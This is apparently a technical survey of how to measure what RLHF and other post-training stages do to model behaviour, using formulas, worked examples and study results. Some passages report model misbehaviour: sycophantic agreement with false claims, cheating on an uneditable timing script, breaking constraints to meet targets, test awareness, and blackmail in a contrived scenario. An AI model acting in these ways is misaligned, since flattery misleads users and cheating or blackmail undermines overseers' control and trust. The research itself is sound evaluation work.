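The same reward adds 24.4 points to one model and 1.7 points to the other. The difference comes mostly from p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. Shapira and colleagues conclude that RLHF has little to amplify in a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. But that protection depends on β. At β = 0.1, the same reward raises the second model from 1% to 99.6%.

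At β = 1, the log-odds for both models in the table shift by exactly 1, which is the reward gap divided by β. Two developers who report very different percentage-point effects may therefore have used the same reward on different starting models.

When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g,\,r).$$

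For a 0-or-1 statistic, the direction then depends only on which group of responses has the higher average reward. In the example, the approximation gives 0.24/β. At β = 1 this is 24.0 points, close to the exact 24.4. At β = 0.1 it is 240 points, which is impossible.

Best-of-N has its own version, which involves no training and no β. Let U(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. A response wins if the other N − 1 samples all score no higher, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the N samples could be the winner. The change in the average of g is therefore

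$$N\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big).$$

This formula depends on how the reward model ranks the responses but not on the size of the gaps between their scores. The proof assumes that no two responses tie for first place. With only two possible scores, ties are common, and the formula would give an impossible 115% for agreement after best-of-4. The correct figure is 87.0%, because the selected response corrects the user only if all four samples do, which happens with probability 0.6⁴, or 13.0%.

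Best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N, but RLHF has no such limit. For a behaviour that starts at 40%, ideal RLHF at β ≈ 0.43 would match best-of-4. For one that starts at 1%, the same RLHF would raise the rate to 9.2%, compared with 3.9% for best-of-4. A best-of-N trial is therefore a better guide to the direction of RLHF's effect than to its size.

### Testing the predicted direction

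Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions from the public SycophancyEval set in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's own with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 128 responses, 64 with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They then scored all the responses with public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, which other developers had trained on human comparisons.

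Agreement scored higher on average than correction for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The figure was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts and similar across the reward models. Weak optimisation would therefore make a model agree less on most prompts. Whether agreement rises over the whole set depends on the size of the score gaps and on how evenly the starting model splits between agreeing and correcting. The experiment fixed that split at 64 to 64, so it can indicate the direction of the change in agreement for each prompt but not its size.

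The two instructions may also have produced different styles. If the agreeing responses had a more encouraging tone, a reward model that gives higher scores for that tone would score them higher even if agreement itself had no effect on the score. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. At least one of the questions asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, so there was no false belief to correct.

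To test direction, they split the prompts by which group of responses had scored higher and applied best-of-N to a separate SFT model based on Llama 3. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The useful finding is that a gap measured on responses other models had written to instruction also held for responses the SFT model wrote without such instructions. The result doesn't really test the best-of-N formula, which is a mathematical identity.

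A version of the same SFT model trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than the SFT model did. This is weaker support because the comparison pools both groups of prompts, and its developers may have used a different reward from the ones in the experiment.

### Training that stops short of the ideal

Korbak and colleagues treat choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the chosen target as separate failures. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy π falls short of the best possible value of the objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the target, π*.

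This shortfall can look small while the behaviour is still far from its predicted level. In the example with a 40% start and β = 1, the objective begins at 0.400 and can reach at most 0.523. A run that stops at 55% agreement has an objective of 0.504. It has achieved 85% of the possible gain in the objective, but agreement has risen by only 15 of the predicted 24.4 percentage points.

PPO and GRPO (a related method that scores each response against others to the same prompt) also use surrogate objectives that only approximate the KL-penalised one, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. Some runs have no KL penalty at all, including most of the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Without the penalty, the ideal solution would be a model that gives only its highest-scoring response, and what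 the trained model does depends on when training stops. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton did vary the penalty, it acted much like stopping early, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to other settings. For runs without a penalty, the KL divergence reached in training is a better guide to the size of the effect than β.

### Rare responses with very high scores

A few unusual responses can reverse the prediction for weak optimisation. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example in which every agreeing response scores 1 and almost every correction scores 0, but a few corrections score very high. Suppose 1% of the corrections score 5. The average correction scores only 0.05, so weak optimisation favours agreement. Starting from 40%, the results are:

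| β | Agreement, weak-optimisation estimate | Agreement, ideal solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.6% | 44.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 42.3% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 2.2% |

At β = 0.5, a correction that scores 5 has a weight of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, compared with 7.4 for an agreeing response. These corrections make up only 0.6% of the starting model's output but almost all of the predicted output after training.

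The exact formula handles this correctly if one knows the scores of the rare responses, but a small sample may not contain any of those responses. Even a sample of 64 corrections would include no high-scoring ones about half the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation, because the policy must generate a response before the reward can reinforce it. A short run might never produce the responses that dominate the ideal solution, in which case the weak-optimisation estimate could be more accurate.

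### Learning shared across prompts

A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that changes its answer to one can also change its answers to others. The ideal solution doesn't account for this because it treats each prompt separately.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) analyses how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the frequency of a wrong answer that an automatic checker accepts on some prompts and rejects on others. Each acceptance also makes the answer more likely on related prompts, including those where the checker would reject it, and each rejection makes it less likely in the same way. To a first approximation, these effects across prompts make the wrong answer more common if the fraction of its probability that falls on prompts where the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. The calculation gives more weight to prompts that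 influence each other strongly. If that fraction is 40%, the answer becomes more common while the policy passes 30% of checks and less common once it passes 50%. The analysis covers only this influence between prompts, and it predicts whether the answer will become more or less common but not by how much.

Something similar could happen with agreement. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, and the model processes the two kinds of prompt similarly, training may shift its behaviour on both in the same direction. The formula would then be wrong for one group. The best-of-N experiment could not have detected this, because it selects responses separately for each prompt and changes no weights.

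### Reward overoptimisation

Past a certain point, training a policy to score higher on a reward model makes its responses worse, a problem known as reward overoptimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements, using GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

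The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, they found that the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with different constants a and b for each method. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The team chose the best-of-N curve from data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

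Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so equal KL divergences do not mean equal amounts of optimisation across methods.

The covariance formula helps to explain why the gold score rises and then falls. As 1/β increases, the ideal solution's average of any statistic g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g with the reward, measured under the current policy rather than the reference model. If g is the gold score and the reward is the proxy score, the average gold score peaks when higher proxy scores no longer go with higher gold scores among the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout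 the comparison data, the proxy may reward length itself, and a policy trained against it may eventually produce answers so long that more length no longer helps.

The covariance formula still holds under overoptimisation, so a developer who predicts agreement from the proxy's own scores can still be right. But the developer can go wrong by assuming that quality will keep rising with the reward because the two rose together at the start. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound which implies that a reward model's errors can matter more as the policy moves towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data.

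*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to DPO and related methods, reporting overoptimisation even though these methods train no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the largest gain in gold score that best-of-N could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million would raise it by only about 41%. The same pattern appeared with an approximation of π* computed by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. Anyone with a reward model can estimate the effect of ideal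 RLHF this way without training, but the estimate can't include responses too rare to appear in the sample.

### A forecast before training

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses the covariance to predict how replacing one reward model with another would change a model's behaviour. Developers use the current policy to generate about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, then score the responses with both reward models on a common scale. For each behaviour, they calculate its covariance with the change in score (new minus old) across the responses to each prompt, then average over the prompts. A positive average predicts that the new reward model will make the behaviour more common than the old one would have.

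The procedure uses the covariance only to predict the direction of the effect. To predict its size, developers fit one coefficient per behaviour to the results of an earlier change in the same training pipeline. The coefficient can correct for regular departures from the ideal, such as a run that always stops short by about the same amount, but not for responses that the sample missed. A batch of 16 responses would contain none of the rare corrections from the table above about 91% of the time.

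Developers track the KL divergence during training because the forecast may fail once the divergence is large. They also repeat the calculation at checkpoints, using new responses from each checkpoint's policy. If the covariance has changed sign, the reward is now pushing the behaviour in the opposite direction from the original forecast.

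## Comparing a model before and after RLHF

Developers can measure the effect of RLHF by comparing test results from the checkpoints just before and just after it. This is the most common method because it needs no reward model and no further training. It works if the two checkpoints differ only by RLHF and the test is fair to both. Many published comparisons fail to meet one of these conditions.

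### From prompts to an estimate

Suppose a researcher wants to know how RLHF changes agreement with false claims. The researcher collects n prompts in which a user makes such a claim, sends each one to both checkpoints, and samples k responses from each. A response that agrees scores g = 1, and any other scores 0. For prompt i, the difference is

$$d_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g(x_i,y^{\text{after}}_{ij})-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g(x_i,y^{\text{before}}_{ij}).$$

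The estimated effect is the average of the $d_i$. Its standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way.

With 400 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, agreement might rise from 20% before RLHF to 30% after it, with a standard deviation of s = 0.4 in the per-prompt differences. The standard error of the increase is then 2 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 14 points. Treating the 3,200 responses from each model as independent would give an interval of about 8 to 12 points, which is too narrow because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Adding prompts reduces the standard error more than adding responses per prompt. Unlimited sampling on the same 400 prompts would lower it only to 1.7 points, while doubling the number of prompts would lower it to 1.4.

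A model may have changed even when the interval around the measured change includes zero. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) measured which brands Olmo models recommend at each stage of training. Half of Olmo 3's preference pairs consist of an answer from Qwen3-32B and one from a much smaller model, so DPO could plausibly have pushed Olmo towards the brands Qwen recommends most. Olmo's preference for those brands fell by 4 points in the 7-billion-parameter pipeline and rose by 3 in the 32-billion one, but both 90% intervals include zero, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

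Such intervals also don't include variation between training runs. Developers usually run a training stage once, and a second run with a different random seed might give a somewhat different model.

### Fair prompts for a base model

SFT and RLHF checkpoints from one pipeline normally accept the same prompts. A base model is harder to test because it continues text rather than answering questions. Given "Name a tree.", it may well continue with "Name a flower." and the rest of a worksheet.

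Chat templates also make the comparison harder. A chat template is the fixed layout, with special markers for each speaker's turn, that software applies to a message before an assistant receives it. A base model may have had little or no training on those markers, but removing them for both models gives the assistant an unfamiliar format. If the two models have different default system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the comparison also partly measures the effect of those instructions.

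One remedy is to give the base model several worked examples before the test question. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in a 1-billion-parameter model, used eight examples for base checkpoints and none for post-trained ones. This is reasonable for mathematics but riskier when measuring agreement with false claims, because a base model copies the behaviour in the examples as well as their format. If every example corrects the user, the base model will probably correct the user too.

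Another remedy is to compare the probabilities that each model gives to a fixed list of answers, without sampling any text. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, did both. The study asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and found the most common answer in each. It then put the same questions to checkpoints from several open pipelines. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the apparent effect of SFT depends heavily on the measurement:

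| Measurement | Base model | SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers that match the most common one | 23% | 54% |
| Categories where the model ranks that answer first among about six candidates | 68% | 68% |
| Average share of the candidates' probability on that answer | 44% | 58% |

The 31-point rise in sampled answers is partly due to the model learning to answer at all. The ranking suggests that the base model already had the preference, and the probabilities suggest that SFT strengthened it. But the candidates are the most popular answers among the 105 models, so the lower two rows leave out anything else the base model might have written.

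The choice of measurement method can affect the result even when comparing two post-trained checkpoints. *How Language Models Learn Taste* estimated brand preferences both from log-probabilities and by sampling. The two estimates mostly agreed within a few points, but for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO, one was 36% and the other 51%. The measured change from DPO was either 2 points or 14, depending on which estimate is used.

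### Temperature, serving and judges

Sampling temperature can hide or exaggerate a change. Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether the model agrees with the user, and RLHF raises the probability of agreement from 60% to 90%. At temperature 1, the change is 30 percentage points. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, both checkpoints always agree, so the change is zero. A shift from 49% to 51% would be 2 points at temperature 1 but 100 points at temperature 0.

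Parikh's results include two DeepSeek models, v3-0324 and v3.2, that descend from the same base model but differ in later training. At temperature 1, v3.2 gave much more unusual answers, with an average surprisal of 3.23 bits against 1.61 for v3-0324. Surprisal measures how rare an answer is among the other models' answers, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. At temperature 0, the averages were 2.03 and 1.48, and the gap was about a third as large. The later training had mostly widened the range of answers that v3.2 samples.

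A researcher who tests through an API may not be able to control the temperature. When Parikh requested temperature 0, answers from 47 of the 105 models stayed as varied as before. The way a model is run can also affect its score. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits when Parikh ran it locally at reduced numerical precision and 1.90 bits through an API. That gap is larger than any change Parikh measured between SFT and the end of post-training, so both checkpoints should run on the same setup.

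Free-form responses usually need a judge to score them, often another language model. Suppose 10% of responses from both checkpoints endorse a false claim, and the judge catches 90% of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of the other responses before RLHF but 15% afterwards, because the new style sounds warmer. The measured rates are then 13.5% and 22.5%, and the 9-point difference comes entirely from the judge. To find such an error, someone has to check a sample of each checkpoint's responses by hand and compare the judge's error rates.

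Automatic measures that don't use a judge can go wrong in a similar way. In a pilot for the census, Parikh compared free-form answers by their embeddings (numerical representations of text), and Ernie 4.5 looked like the most unusual model. The difference came from the length and formatting of its answers. When it had to answer in one word, Ernie was more conventional than most models.

### The Gemini test

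Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared two frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, before and after the post-training that follows SFT. The company's interpretability team made the "before" versions by training the pretrained models on Gemini's SFT data, and used the production models as the "after" versions.

| Test | What the team measured |
|---|---|
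| ODCV, a public benchmark for agents with targets to meet | Breaking constraints to meet the target |
| Single-prompt alignment dilemmas, based on the auditing tool Petri | Wrong decisions, and awareness of being in a test |
| Harmful prompts, and harmless ones that look harmful | Unsafe answers and needless refusals |
| A programming task with a timing script that the model may not edit | Cheating |
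| 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of AI Studio | Several unwanted behaviours in the model's thoughts and responses |

The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly throughout. The team had not expected this, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. They warned against extending the claim to other model families and said it might not hold for future Gemini models.

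The test is good evidence about the net effect of every stage after SFT, but it doesn't isolate RLHF. If one later stage made the model cheat more and another made it cheat less, the totals before and after could match even though both stages changed its behaviour.

Similar scores can also hide real differences in rare behaviours. The team said that many of the positives in the AI Studio test were probably false. If an unwanted behaviour doubled from 0.5% to 1%, and the judge caught 90% of cases but wrongly flagged 3% of normal responses, the measured rate would rise only from 3.4% to 3.9%.

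One reader also asked how much of the result came from SFT and how much from pretraining, which comparing SFT-only and production models can't show. The question is worth taking seriously because *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that discussion of AI in pretraining text affects how aligned a model is, and that post-training weakens this effect without removing it.

The post describes the SFT data only as the Gemini mixture, and one reader asked whether "SFT" meant training on ordinary example answers or everything that uses SFT's loss, including training on the outputs of a model with a special system prompt. Another asked whether the data and settings exactly matched those of the production run. If they didn't, the SFT-only model differs from the model that production RLHF started from, and the comparison measures that difference as well as the effect of RLHF.

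The most direct objection was that DeepMind's reinforcement learning might be bad at teaching safety. The test can't rule this out, because it measures only what one company's later training did to these two models. A developer with a stronger safety reward might see a large difference.

### Follow-up experiments on Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, examines where in the SFT data Gemini's habits come from. It covers three traits of the SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Olmo 3 showed none of these traits after SFT.

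The team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts and varied only which model had written the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. So the answers were largely responsible for both traits. Distress fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts and depended little on which model wrote the answers.

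In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for just those prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced the date confusion, while using Olmo's for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed it. But deleting those prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. Milder versions of the behaviour elsewhere in the data may make up for the deleted examples, which would help explain why filtering works badly. The blackmail result is harder to interpret. Almost every such swap affected it, and the team suspected that Olmo avoided blackmail only because it wasn't capable enough to notice the opportunity.

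These experiments change what the original result means for RLHF. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been through reinforcement learning before it wrote the answers, so SFT on them may have passed on behaviours from that training. The same may have happened when Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Testing this would require a teacher model that had never been through reinforcement learning.

The team has since tried to use SFT to improve behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents that attribute good traits to Gemini, then on chats that demonstrate them. The chat training made the traits hold up in unfamiliar situations. Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* presents all three posts as part of a programme that works with the Gemini teams to put its findings into production. Outside the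 company, Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to study how a model's dispositions before heavy reinforcement learning affect the outcome of that training.

### Comparisons that combine SFT and RLHF

Many well-known claims about RLHF rest on a weaker comparison, between a base model and a finished assistant. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains a famous example. It tests calibration, meaning whether the answers that a model considers 70% likely are right 70% of the time. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

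$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group b. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the pretrained GPT-4 had an error of 0.007. The post-trained model, whose training included PPO, had an error of 0.074.

The 0.074 reflects the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, which can't be separated without scores for the SFT checkpoint. It therefore doesn't prove that RLHF makes models overconfident, though people often cite it as proof. RLHF could have that effect. If a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and A's reward is 1 point higher than the alternative's, ideal RLHF at β = 1 raises the probability to 86%, even if such answers are still right only 70% of the time. SFT could have a similar effect if its examples state answers confidently regardless of how likely the model is to be right.

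The same problem affects research on the words that chatbots overuse. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT overuses and whose use in scientific abstracts had spiked without another obvious explanation. To look for a cause, Juzek and Ward gave human-written and ChatGPT-written abstracts to Llama 2 Base and Llama 2 Chat and measured each model's per-word entropy, which they interpret as surprise. The base model scored about the same on both kinds of text (1.616 and 1.633), while the chat model scored lower on ChatGPT's abstracts (0.886) than on human ones (1.051). Something in Llama's post-training had made ChatGPT's style more familiar, but the test can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, or show whether the difference comes from the overused words or the rest of the style.

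Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 Base and Instruct the first half of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to continue. This is a fair task for a base model, which is trained to continue text. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's output to 51.4 in the Instruct model's, an increase of more than 8,000%. The increase is real, but the percentage is very uncertain because the base model produced only about 2.3 million words, so 0.6 per million is just one or two occurrences. "Radar" also became more frequent, because a few abstracts were about radar and the Instruct model stuck to the topic better.

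Juzek and Ward acknowledge that Instruct differs from Base in instruction tuning, safety training and tool use as well as in DPO, but argue that nobody has shown that these other differences cause word overuse. Parikh's checkpoints are a counterexample, showing that SFT can introduce an overused word and later stages can reduce it. When Parikh asked models to "pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The Olmo 3.1 32B base model never chose it in 199 valid answers. After SFT it was the model's top answer, at 14%. It fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

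Juzek and Ward also tested directly whether people prefer such words. They had Llama Instruct write many versions of 50 abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version containing many of the words Instruct favours and one containing few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and excluded 187 for failing attention checks, answering too fast or completing too little. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

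The paper calls this preference highly significant (p < 0.01), but that test treats the ratings as independent, even though each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs, but its z-score of 33 comes from comparing the 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%, which would mean no preference. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% interval from roughly 49% to 56%, which includes 50%. The preference may well exist, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

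A 52.4% win rate also looks too small to explain the rise in "nuanced". It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. At β = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about 2.6, but "nuanced" became dozens of times more common. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that people have learned to dislike the word. If so, raters in earlier years may have responded differently, and a new experiment can't recover their preferences.

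### Comparing models token by token

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a method for finding where in a response two models diverge, which averages over whole responses don't show. An aligned model, such as Llama 2 Chat, generates an answer. The researcher then runs the base model on that answer and looks up where each token ranks in the base model's predictions for that position.

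For Llama 2 7B, about 78% of the tokens the tuned model generated were also the base model's top prediction, and about 8% fell outside the base model's top three. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as discourse markers and safety disclaimers. Many readers took this to mean that alignment is superficial.

Comparing token ranks can understate how much RLHF changes a model's behaviour. The base model always sees the aligned model's earlier tokens, so the comparison doesn't test whether it would have produced them itself. If an answer about the Great Wall begins with "Actually, no", any competent model can continue with the correction, and the whole change in behaviour may lie in those opening words. The comparison also misses changes in probability that don't affect rank. A top-ranked token that goes from 40% to 99% counts as unshifted, although the model's answers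 have become much less varied.

Log-ratios use the probabilities. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum over its tokens,

$$\log\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_1(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens. Suppose that in a 100-token answer, 95 tokens become 5% more probable and the other five become 50 times more probable. Those five account for about 81% of the total. A few shifted tokens can thus make up most of the difference between two models.

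The 2023 analysis compared base models with finished assistants, so it could not show whether SFT or RLHF caused the shifts. Later tests use checkpoints from separate training stages. Parikh found that SFT leaves the ranking of popular answers unchanged, which fits the idea that post-training mostly strengthens existing preferences. *How Language Models Learn Taste* found less support for one version of this idea, in which DPO promotes the answers that the base model ranked second. The brand that the study's panel picked was the base model's second choice in only 2 or 3 of 26 product categories, and DPO didn't favour the second choice over the panel's brand.

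### Applying a small model's change to a large one

Log-ratios can also transfer a change between models. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) proposed emulated fine-tuning, which treats the log-ratio between a small tuned model and its base as a reward and applies it to a large base model. At each token the combined prediction is

$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

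Suppose a reply can begin only with "Yes" or "Actually". Tuning raises the small model's probability of "Actually" from 10% to 40%, a factor of 4, and lowers its probability of "Yes" from 90% to 60%, a factor of two-thirds. The large base model starts at 20% for "Actually" and 80% for "Yes". The method multiplies these probabilities by the same factors and rescales them to sum to 100%, which gives "Actually" a probability of 60%.

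In the original experiments, applying the log-ratio between a small model's tuned and untuned versions to a large model recovered most of the gain in factual accuracy that comes from tuning the large model, without training it. To measure RLHF, a researcher would take small models from just before and just after RLHF and apply their log-ratio to a large SFT model. This gives a forecast of what RLHF would do at the larger scale.

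More recent checkpoints show that such forecasts can miss some behaviours. In Parikh's tests, SFT raised the share of popular answers by 31 points in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 but by only 12 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The smaller pipeline never produced "serendipity" in 50 attempts at any stage, so its log-ratio could hardly have predicted the larger model's tendency to give that answer.

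### Open models with checkpoints for each stage

Several developers now release enough checkpoints for outsiders to make these comparisons:

| Family | Released checkpoints |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Base, SFT, DPO and final, with steps from pretraining and from the Instruct model's training |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Base, SFT, DPO and after reinforcement learning, with steps from pretraining |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1) | Base, SFT, DPO and after reinforcement learning |
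| DeepSeekMath, MiMo, InternLM2 | Base and SFT, among others |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Base and final only |

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used seven checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B Instruct alone, enough to show when during training a change appears. Other studies have used the Olmo and Tülu checkpoints to study flattery and a loss of safety during post-training. InternLM2 is the more relevant family for RLHF in the narrow sense, because its developers released an SFT model and a chat model that they trained further with PPO against a reward model.

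A checkpoint's name doesn't always indicate which checkpoint it was trained from. Ettinger and colleagues started the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning. Comparing the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT, even though the Instruct model's short answers show no sign of the first.

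Open checkpoints may also lack the behaviour people want to explain. *Not X, but When* (2026) studied a Mandarin construction that chatbots overuse. In models available through APIs, it appeared 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human writing. The researchers also tested 12 checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from DeepSeekMath, Tülu 3, OLMo 2, MiMo and InternLM2, on the same 1,061 prompts. Ten of them used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. Because these checkpoints show so little overuse at any training stage, comparing them can't show which stage causes it in the API models.

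## Retraining with one factor changed at a time

The checkpoints a developer releases from successive training stages usually differ in data, algorithm and amount of training all at once. A researcher who trains the models can instead compare two groups of runs that start from the same checkpoint, use the same prompts and differ in only one factor. If the finished models behave differently by more than chance would explain, that factor is the cause. These experiments provide the best available evidence about causes, but they are expensive, so nearly all of them use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It is also difficult to keep everything else the same.

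### Random seeds

A random seed determines the order in which a model sees its training examples and, in reinforcement learning, which responses the policy happens to sample. The uncertainty in a comparison therefore depends on the number of runs. With $R_1$ treated runs and $R_0$ control runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{R_1}+\frac{s_0^2}{R_0}},$$

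where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations between runs in each group.

Suppose three treated models agree with false claims 27%, 31% and 35% of the time, and three control models do so 20%, 24% and 28% of the time. The averages differ by 7 points, with a standard error of 3.3. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, from −2 to 16 points. Testing each model on more prompts would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the spread is between runs. Ten runs per group with the same spread would give an interval of about 3 to 11 points.

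For RLHF, each repeat should also include fitting a new reward model. If all the runs share one, the interval doesn't account for that reward model's chance errors, which the policy may have learned.

### Control arms

A control arm is a group of runs that keeps part of the treatment and drops the rest. Three are especially useful for RLHF:

| Control arm | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
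| SFT on the preferred responses | The responses that raters chose | The rejected responses, the reward model and reinforcement learning |
| SFT on best-of-N samples | The reward model's judgements | Reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning on a deliberately simple reward | The algorithm and the prompts | Everything the reward model learned from raters except the simple feature |

If a behaviour becomes as common in a control arm as under RLHF, the parts of RLHF that the control omits weren't needed to produce it. Blank and colleagues used a control of the first kind, extra SFT on the preferred responses.

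The best-of-N arm needs to optimise the reward about as strongly as the RLHF arm does. In the example with 40% agreement at the start, best-of-4 raised agreement to 87.0% and ideal RLHF at β = 1 raised it to 64.4%, although both used the same reward. That gap comes from the difference in optimisation strength, and is not evidence that reinforcement learning makes models agree less. One remedy is to choose N so that both models reach the same average reward, then compare their behaviour. Matching on KL divergence is less reliable, as Gao and colleagues' measurements showed.

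### A reward that only measures length

The best-known simple reward is response length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward based only on length. In the three settings they tried, this achieved most of the improvement over the SFT model that RLHF with a learned reward model had produced.

The share of a gain that a control reproduces is

$$\frac{\text{length-only score}-\text{SFT score}}{\text{RLHF score}-\text{SFT score}}.$$

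If RLHF raises a win rate from 50% to 60% and training on the length reward raises it to 57%, the length reward reproduces 70% of the gain. The other features the reward model learned might also produce most of the gain on their own, since longer answers often contain more information, so the remaining 3 points don't necessarily measure the effect of those features.

The result also depends on who judges the answers. If the judge prefers long answers regardless of their content, a model trained to maximise length will score well without being much better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this bias in a popular automatic benchmark by estimating which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.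 A researcher who wants to know what else RLHF changes should therefore include a training run that rewards only length and a test that controls for length.

### Value Drifts

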